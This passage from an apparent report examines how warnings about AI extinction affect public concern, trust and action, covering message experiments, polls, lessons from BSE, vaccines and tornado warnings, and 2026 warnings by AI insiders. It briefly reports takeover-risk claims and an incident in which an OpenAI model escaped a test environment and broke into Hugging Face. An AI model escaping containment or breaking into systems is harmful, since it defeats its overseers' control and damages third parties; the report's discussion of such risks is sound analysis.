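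Participants thought present harms were much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same. Perhaps many of them, like the people Derek Parfit had in mind, don't see extinction as uniquely bad. But a ten-point scale also leaves little room to rate extinction higher if someone has already given misinformation an eight.

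The experiments tested whether individuals stop worrying about one danger when they read about another. The *Nature* editors and the House of Lords were at least as concerned with what institutions do. A day that a legislative committee spends on extinction is unavailable for biased software, whereas a reader can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. To test these institutional effects, researchers would have to examine budgets and legislative calendars from before and after extinction became a prominent issue, because experiments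 with headlines can't measure them.

### Jobs and children

Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues give a different reason for campaigners to spend less time on extinction. They think messages about it fail to get people to act.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans to compare 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative.

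The jobs theme came first, and the children theme also did very well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children got similar scores, so that theme's success didn't depend on a single message. Mental health scored badly mainly because respondents disliked one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. The existential risk theme also had only three messages, and another writer might have produced better ones.

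Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge they have no direct evidence that any of these processes affects how people respond to messages about AI.

The first explanation, that people turn away from death, doesn't fit the experimental results very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, but they did better than messages about extinction. The public's strong interest in teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots is also hard to explain this way. Familiarity is a better explanation, because people have seen wars and know teenagers.

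In Google search data from the same paper, searches for "AI extinction" stayed low even after well-known scientists and company leaders warned about it in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with searches about AI and suicide. This suggests that one concrete tragedy raised interest in regulation more than several years of general warnings did. But someone who searches for regulation after reading about a teenager's death may be looking for age limits on chatbots.

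Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about AI's effects on jobs and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce catastrophic risks, but they accept that politicians might stop at parental controls. Another difficulty is that people in their focus groups cared a lot about their jobs but seldom connected this worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

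### Why the findings are compatible

At first sight, these studies seem to disagree about whether extinction warnings work. They mostly measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 people before and after an article or video | Average estimate of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 people before and after a talk | Average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
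| Field | 111 experts, four short texts | No clear change in beliefs |
| Johanna | 1,200 people, three articles and a control group | Fearful article raised perceived risk most; all three raised support for regulation |
| Mock news articles, 2024 | Articles on harms or benefits, and a control group | Article on harms raised support for regulation by 0.21 points out of 7 |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people, three sets of headlines and a control group | Extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe, with no consistent loss of concern about present harms |
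| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people choosing among 18 messages | Jobs most compelling, existential risk least |

An invented example shows how all of this could be true at once. Suppose 3,000 people are randomly divided into three equal groups, and everyone can sign a petition for AI regulation. In the first group, which reads nothing, the average estimate of extinction risk is 10% and 20 people sign. In the second, which reads about extinction, the average estimate is 17% and 40 people sign. In the third, which reads about jobs, the average estimate is 10% and 70 people sign.

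In this example, the extinction message raised perceived risk and doubled the number of signatures, but it would still rank below the jobs message in a comparison like the one Trippenbach and colleagues ran. It would also have ranked below the jobs message if only 20 people had signed after reading it, so a campaigner can't tell from a last-place result whether a message is weak or useless.

There are good reasons to expect messages about jobs to do better than messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a five-country survey in which 57% of people were already concerned about AI's effect on employment. A message about jobs can start from that concern and suggest something to do about it, whereas one about extinction may have to spend most of its space convincing many readers that the danger is real.

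None of these studies included an experiment like the invented one, with an extinction message, a jobs message, a control group and a real action that anyone could take. Hoes and Gilardi came closest. They had separate groups for extinction and present harms and recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article doesn't give the results. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the claim that concrete harms mobilise people better will depend largely on people's guesses about what would move them to act. Those guesses may be wrong, because the trial in 63 countries showed that a message could make people more willing to share a post but less willing to do tedious work to plant trees.

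It would also matter what the petition asked for. People who have read about jobs might happily sign one for retraining schemes and ignore one for limits on dangerous research. (Whether it is honest to lead with jobs when extinction is the main worry is a separate question.)

### What Americans tell pollsters

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in October 2025, with a margin of error of about three points. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 58% had used a chatbot, and 85% of those people had found chatbots helpful. Someone can consistently fear AI and use chatbots, since one person giving them up does almost nothing to reduce the danger.

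Politico commissioned another poll in September 2026, after several days of public warnings by AI researchers. According to SmarterArticles, 17% of the 2,064 respondents thought it almost certain that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) added these figures together and described all three groups as fearful. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) more accurately described them as seeing a risk, because someone who sees a moderate risk of something happening "someday" may not be afraid of it.

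The two polls asked different questions, which weakens SmarterArticles' reading of them as evidence that the September warnings had changed people's minds. Someone who sees a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity could easily say that this is unlikely, and so count towards the 63% but not the 53%.

The wording of a question can make a large difference. In one YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. In Verasight's summer 2025 survey, *People worry AI could dominate humans*, 69% were concerned about AI "dominating humans". Domination is a broader idea than extinction, and the answer options also differed. Verasight offered three degrees of concern and one option for a lack of concern, while YouGov offered two of each.

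Polls that repeat a question are a better guide to change. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. Concern rose between March 2025 and a later YouGov poll that year, so Trippenbach and colleagues' impression that it had stalled was already becoming outdated. By September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned had risen to 61%, from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives had hardly changed, at 44% compared with 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. These figures suggest that a message tested in 2023 might be received differently now, though they don't show why opinion changed.

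People can agree that a danger exists without giving it priority. In the YouGov survey about technology, 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, about twice as many as were concerned about the end of the human race. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but people were much more worried about somebody using AI to harm others. In a June 2025 survey that Trippenbach and colleagues drew on, people named important problems without prompting, and AI came below war, climate change and unemployment.

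SmarterArticles also pointed out that AI was not among the 16 national problems listed in a March 2026 Gallup survey. That is weak evidence about priorities, since respondents couldn't say they were worried about a problem Gallup hadn't listed.

Worry about jobs has grown too. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. This may make messages about employment even more effective than they were when Trippenbach and colleagues tested them. It may also give campaigners less need to raise the subject.

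Support for some kind of regulation is already very high. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, so even an excellent message can add little to support for them. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% to carry on. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Campaigners may gain more by getting existing supporters to care enough to contact a politician or change their vote. Few of these experiments tried to measure that.

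As evidence that people weren't acting, SmarterArticles cited a march in London in February 2026. About 300 people took part, a small number for a city of nine million, though the organisers described it as the largest protest yet specifically about AI safety. The march took place in Britain more than six months before the September warnings, so it can't show how Americans responded to them. SmarterArticles published its verdict on 12 October, saying that nothing had happened, but a month or so after the warnings was early to judge a political movement.

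## Do alarming and reassuring messages cost trust?

Most people in these experiments read one message from a stranger, but scientists, officials and campaigners address the same public for years. A warning or reassurance that works today may make people less willing to believe the next one.

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. He had asked college students to imagine news reports about a nuclear power plant in their community and to rate how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news had much more effect than good news. Slovic thought this was partly because an accident gets more news coverage than a year without one. Distrust also tends to last, because people who distrust the managers avoid dealing with them and discount good news.

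Later studies found the same pattern but qualified it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Negative events again affected trust more than positive ones, but people's existing views of the food also influenced how they responded to the news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's initial trust tended to survive new information. A nuclear leak can look like an exception to someone who trusts the industry and typical to someone who distrusts it. Slovic's asymmetry therefore probably predicts strangers' reactions to a speaker's mistake better than supporters' reactions.

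According to *A Psychological Approach to Understanding* (Eiser and White, 2005), which draws on more than 50 years of research, people trust those who seem knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves. A warning that proves wrong mainly casts doubt on the speaker's knowledge, but a reassurance that proves wrong can also cast doubt on the speaker's honesty if the speaker knew more about the danger than he disclosed.

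### Mad cow disease

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. Officials expected it to behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep not known to infect people, and ministers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

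Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led a public inquiry that spent more than two years examining what had gone wrong. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that nobody had told the public that experts had changed their minds about how likely BSE was to infect humans. It did not accuse the government of hiding the science, and the evidence against the scrapie theory was public as it grew.

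Some of the reassurances also left out a condition. Officials thought beef was safe as long as slaughterhouses and others followed the precautions for keeping infected material out of food. When officials said only that beef was safe, people took them to mean that BSE could not infect humans. The inquiry concluded that this false impression was a significant reason why the public felt betrayed in 1996. The missing condition was important because the inquiry also found serious failures in enforcing the precautions.

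According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, ministers had not deliberately lied but had wanted to prevent a panic and protect beef exports. Phillips described their approach as "sedation". In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2001), an MP said that ministers had not trusted the public to understand risk and uncertainty, and had known since February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about a link with human health.

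The inquiry reached its verdict after BSE was known to have infected people. If it had never infected anyone, many people would probably remember the same reassurances as sensible, and a franker government might have ruined farmers over a danger that never materialised. But even without hindsight, officials can be criticised for not saying that beef's safety depended on the rules being followed. In 1990 they could have said "we think beef is safe as long as these rules are followed, and we will tell you if that changes". That would still have been reassuring, and much easier to defend six years later.

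### Openness about vaccines

Experiments on COVID-19 vaccines offer some evidence of how people respond to franker messages, which the BSE case can't. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, gave more than 13,000 people different descriptions of a vaccine. Some were vague and reassuring, while others were specific about the vaccine's good features or its drawbacks. Half the participants were Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

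Openness about drawbacks made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance, which officials have used to avoid scaring people, didn't increase acceptance, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

But the experiments also show that describing a vaccine's side effects openly can put some people off taking it. If the vaccine is good and people are dying, this does real harm, and the health authority has to hope that the extra trust will be useful later. Aarhus University argues that openness secures long-term trust, which officials will need for booster doses and the next health crisis. This is plausible, but an experiment with written descriptions can't show whether the extra trust lasts that long.

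The loss of trust may be smaller when a message describes both benefits and risks. In April 2021, British researchers took messages urging people to get vaccinated and rewrote them to explain the benefits, the risks and the quality of the evidence. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that people found the balanced messages no less trustworthy than the originals. Those who were initially neutral or negative about the vaccine trusted the balanced messages slightly more.

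The evidence that poor communication did lasting damage is weaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of this group complained that the communication was incomprehensible, and about 61% said important information was missing. These people were explaining their own doubts after the fact, and many might have found another reason to be sceptical if officials had been clearer.

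### Admitting uncertainty

Experts who warn about existential risk have a lot of uncertainty to admit, and many scientists worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this concern in five experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first experiment, some participants read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperatures. Everyone then rated how uncertain the number seemed and how much they trusted it and the people who had produced it.

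The table combines the results of the first four experiments. Each figure is a standardised effect size (d) relative to people who read only the number.

| Outcome | Effect of a numerical range | Effect of a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

People noticed the ranges and trusted the numbers slightly less, but trusted the source about as much as before. The verbal statement that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust more, perhaps because it left readers to guess how wrong the number might be. The pattern was much the same for migration, a more divisive subject, and people's attitudes to immigration didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

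In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article and answered questions about it. Adding a range (between 3.7% and 4.1%) to the unemployment rate of 3.9% had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

These were facts about the present that someone could in principle count, whereas a warning about AI is a forecast. Some evidence suggests that people accept numerical forecasts too. The US National Weather Service warns of tornadoes by outlining the area in danger on a map, without saying how likely a tornado is. In the experiments described in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, people who also saw probabilities understood the danger better and trusted the warning more than people who saw only the outline.

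Forecasters can check tornado probabilities against thousands of storms, though, and nobody can do this for human extinction. An expert who says that the risk from AI is between 1% and 50% is admitting much more ignorance than a statistician who is unsure about a tenth of a percentage point. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of a range made little difference to people's reactions, but this may have been because participants couldn't tell whether a range was wide for an unemployment figure. Anyone can see that 1% and 50% are very different risks.

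Speakers can also admit too much uncertainty. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced its statement that vaccines do not cause autism with one saying that a link could not be ruled out, despite strong evidence against a link. In a study of nearly 3,000 Americans, researchers showed some the old statement and others the new one. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that the new version made people think vaccines were riskier and made them less willing to get vaccinated and less trusting of the CDC. The researchers objected to exaggerating uncertainty, not to being open about it. By the same standard, experts shouldn't say "nobody knows" to alarm people about a catastrophe they privately think is very unlikely, or to calm people about one they think is quite likely.

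### False alarms

An alarming message can lose credibility immediately, as Johanna's fearful article about AI did, or later, if the disaster doesn't happen. The best evidence about later loss of credibility comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue so many of them.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 74% of American tornado warnings over a five-year period were false alarms, meaning that no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force. Most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found little sign that false alarms lead people to stop taking shelter, although many forecasters worry that they will.

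In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes in areas with higher and lower false alarm rates, allowing for other differences. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. Simmons and Sutter inferred that people had ignored warnings, but they didn't observe how people responded.

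Trainor and colleagues asked people about this directly, within a month of a warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, but they perceived no more false alarms than people in other counties did. The weather service doesn't announce when a warning turns out to be false, and people had very different ideas of what counted as a false alarm. People seem unlikely to be discouraged by false alarms they hadn't noticed, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result.

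*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no link in the south-eastern United States between a county's actual false alarm rate and whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because those who follow the weather closely notice both the false alarms and the danger.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) surveyed people about the National Weather Service and found that those who thought it had issued more false alarms or missed more tornadoes trusted it less. People who trusted the service less also said they would be less likely to respond to a future warning. The survey measured only opinions and intentions, but it suggests that a forecaster can't protect her reputation just by warning less often.

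This research gives some reason to think that false alarms make people less responsive, but the effect is much less certain than the fable suggests. It may also be larger for technological risks. Sheltering from a tornado takes perhaps half an hour, so it is worth doing even if three warnings in four are false. Halting AI development for several years would require much greater sacrifices, and people who had given up better medicines or their jobs would have more reason to resent the warning if nothing happened.

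### When the date passes without disaster

A listener who has never heard of a speaker might think it equally likely that the speaker is reliable and the true risk is whatever he says, or that his estimates are worthless and the true risk is only 0.1%. The speaker says there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe by a certain date, and the date passes without one.

If the speaker is reliable, there was a 90% chance of this outcome. If he is worthless, there was a 99.9% chance. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the listener's new degree of trust:

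(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 0.45 ÷ 0.9495 ≈ 47%

The listener's trust has fallen only from 50% to 47%, because the outcome was almost as likely if the speaker was reliable as if he was worthless. Now suppose he had said there was a 90% chance of catastrophe. If he was reliable, there was only a 10% chance that nothing would happen, so the listener's trust falls much further:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 0.05 ÷ 0.5495 ≈ 9%

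The losses add up if a speaker keeps repeating the warning. Someone who announces a 10% risk every decade for five decades, with no catastrophe, ends up with 37%.

The same method works for a reassuring speaker. Suppose she says the risk is 0.1%, and the listener thinks the true risk is 10% if she is unreliable. If nothing happens, trust in her rises from 50% to about 53%. If there is a catastrophe, it falls to about 1%. This looks a lot like Slovic's asymmetry, though the listener is reasoning correctly. A year without a nuclear accident is weak evidence that the plant's managers are competent, while an accident can be strong evidence that they aren't. So at least some of the asymmetry Slovic found may be reasonable.

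### Why audiences may punish the cautious speaker too

The listener in the example remembers the speaker's number, but real listeners may remember only that somebody warned of a catastrophe that never came. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, does something similar when it lists a 1965 forecast by the mathematician I. J. Good as falsified. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which left a substantial chance that nobody would. If the speaker in the example had said 60%, trust in him would have fallen to 29%, which is a serious loss but far from proof that he was worthless.

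Listeners may also blame one speaker for another's mistakes. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now*, collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted disaster. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did, but forecasts that mentioned it had a smaller presence online, so the public is more likely to have heard the ones that sounded certain. When those forecasts fail, the public may lose trust even in a scientist who gave the disaster only a 10% chance.

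A person's failed prediction about one subject can also be used to discredit their warnings about another. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do the job better. Hinton has since admitted being wrong, and Bolt (2026) used the mistake to cast doubt on "AI doomerism" in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article on the conservative website Townhall. The failed forecast is a fair reason to be more careful about Hinton's dates, but it has less bearing on whether people could control a machine much smarter than they are.

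Another weakness of a 10% forecast is that it is compatible with either outcome. A suspicious listener may think the speaker chose a low number to avoid ever being proved wrong. One event can't settle whether that suspicion is right, so Rode and Fischbeck recommend that scientists first build up a record of smaller, short-term predictions that people can check. Such a record would help show whether an AI expert understands how fast the technology is improving, though predicting next year's test scores is still very different from predicting extinction.

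People can also mistake a successful warning for a false one. Before 2000, experts warned that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits, and programmers spent years fixing the problem. When little went wrong, many people decided the danger had been a hoax. The listener in the example should lose less trust in a speaker whose warning led people to take precautions, but it is often hard to tell whether the precautions prevented the disaster.

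Admitting uncertainty at the time is not complete protection either, as Carl Sagan found when critics attacked his warning about nuclear winter.

Rode and Fischbeck point out that people observe apocalyptic forecasts "only in their failure", since nobody would be left to credit a correct one. Even if the forecasters are good, the public will therefore see only failures. A 10% risk of extinction in each of ten periods would still leave a 35% chance of surviving all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A long list of failed predictions is therefore good evidence against people who were sure of disaster, but much weaker evidence against people who thought the risk was modest.

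Some people keep their faith after the predicted date of a catastrophe passes. The Breakthrough Institute's *After Revelatory Environmentalism*, which is critical of environmental doomsaying, quotes the literary critic Frank Kermode's remark that apocalypse can be "disconfirmed without being discredited". This agrees with the surveys in which existing trust survived new information. A campaigner who judges the damage to trust by talking to supporters will therefore underestimate it, because supporters are the most likely to forgive a failed warning.

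### Reassuring forecasts also fail

The early entries in the online archive are all about people who expected too much of AI. For example, the economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In the last two years, most forecasters have instead expected too little, so someone who had read only the early entries would wrongly expect new forecasts to be too bold.

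In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. The leaders of AI companies, whom people often accuse of hype, were only a little too optimistic. Some of the forecasts missed by a wide margin:

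| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
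| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most forecasters about both tests. Hardly anybody came close in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made one of the few accurate predictions in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

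Forecasters didn't underestimate everything. Most expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. His own forecast of AI companies' revenue for the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Forecasts for the previous year were also more accurate. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI's review of an earlier survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other tests were fairly close, but the one for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. So people who followed AI closely could predict a year ahead reasonably well, at least on some subjects.

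These forecasts were about how fast AI would progress, not whether it would cause a catastrophe. AI could improve faster than expected and still be safe, and a company leader who predicted its progress correctly might be badly wrong about whether anyone can control it. Todd's results do weaken one common reassurance, that there is no need to worry yet because powerful AI is decades away. Anyone who relied on the researchers' 2054 estimate expected the mathematics about 28 years too late. The results are much less damaging to experts who expected fast progress but were reassuring because they thought developers could keep the machines under control.

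## Does it matter who gives the warning and what they stand to gain?

People judge speakers by their motives as well as their past predictions. In 2026 many of the most prominent warnings about AI came from people who were building it, some at companies preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics said these warnings were advertising.

### The warnings of 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They thought AI might soon automate AI research, and that the technology could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work. ABC13 Houston ran the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), though the employees had asked only for the ability to slow down.

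On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, and wrote that both were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI behave as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

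Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September and outlined possible legislation on 30 November. That same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Between these two appeals, Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots from human feedback and had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. He began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military (Wells (2026), in *Driverless*). He put the risk for the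 next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely cause can still have a probability well below half, because people die of many things. Wells's subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us", was therefore a stronger claim.

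In response, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, while President Trump dismissed efforts to limit it as a "conspiracy" (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

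### The sales-pitch argument

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) gives the clearest version of the argument that warnings about AI help to sell it. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling extremely powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. If a machine could do that, the reasoning goes, it could surely handle office tasks such as e-mail. He accepts that the risks may be real and says the warnings have this effect whether or not anyone intends it.

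The science writer Philip Ball puts more blame on the industry, arguing in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. In his view, the danger is part of the myth, because only a genius could build something so dangerous. The journalist Kat Tenbarge goes further in *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026), calling apocalyptic talk a well-tried way to create market hype and influence regulation.

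These critics make claims about marketing and about regulation, and some of their allies also say the speakers are insincere. Each claim could be true without the others.

### Do warnings make a company look powerful?

There is some evidence that warnings make the technology look powerful. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction led people to think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. But this doesn't show whether readers thought better of a particular company, or would have paid more for its products or shares.

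The historical evidence is stronger. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building advanced AI and helped DeepMind find funding. Yudkowsky certainly wasn't trying to advertise DeepMind. But if Altman was right, some people heard that AI might become powerful enough to destroy the world and decided to build it or invest in it.

Anthropic went public ten weeks after Coxon's posts, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever, so the warnings evidently didn't scare investors away. They may not have attracted investors either, since AI companies' rapid revenue growth is a simpler explanation for the demand.

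AI companies seem to prefer a cheerful message when they advertise to customers. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the television advertisements he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. If warnings of extinction helped sell software, a company might have used them in a commercial by now. Serazio could answer that investors and customers want different things, and that only investors need to believe the technology will change everything.

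The argument is more convincing when applied to a company's reputation for caution. If people think AI is dangerous, they have a reason to prefer the developer that seems most careful, and Anthropic has long presented itself that way. Amodei (2026) openly describes part of this effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Competitors then become more interested in the practice, he says, and customers sometimes have a similar influence. This may well make the whole industry safer, but Anthropic also gains staff, and perhaps sales, from its reputation for caution.

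Frightening language can also make a company look less negligent. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many reports said the model had "gone rogue". In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. On her account, OpenAI didn't have proper security.

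But warnings have drawbacks too. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that even officials and lawmakers who favour AI wanted company leaders to stop talking about catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Curi also cites a poll in which most Americans thought AI was bad for society, though concerns about jobs and data centres may have done more than fear of extinction to make it unpopular.

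### Do warnings lead to rules that protect big companies?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next. The plan would also let the government block dangerous training or releases. Sacks objected that these were fixed costs that only large companies could absorb.

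The economic reasoning is sound. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue 0.01% of that revenue, but a startup that has raised $10 million would have to spend half its money.

Lawmakers could answer much of the objection by exempting small developers. But safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter to remove most of the safeguards. So an exemption that protects competition could also exempt some of the models that advocates want to control.

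The other proposals would mainly restrict the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic, though those companies could also benefit. If every company must wait 90 days between models, the leader has to wait too, but nobody can use the delay to overtake it.

Companies sometimes seek convenient rules while warning about danger. Although Anthropic had broadly opposed overriding state AI laws, in the autumn it proposed a safety bill that would have done so. One of its policy officials later walked back parts of the proposal. Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes rigorous federal ones. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of making vague proposals while really trying to stop states from regulating. Brockman had helped fund Leading the Future, a group that opposed state AI laws and campaigned against Bores. A person can consistently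 prefer one strict federal law to 50 state ones, but voters would need to see the federal law before giving him credit for that preference.

If Sacks is right about capture, Congress should write the rules differently. His objection has no bearing on whether AI might kill people.

### Do the speakers believe what they say?

Serazio and Ball don't rely on the claim that the speakers are lying. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith and that the industry has come to believe its own story. The accusation of deliberate deceit comes more from people like Sacks.

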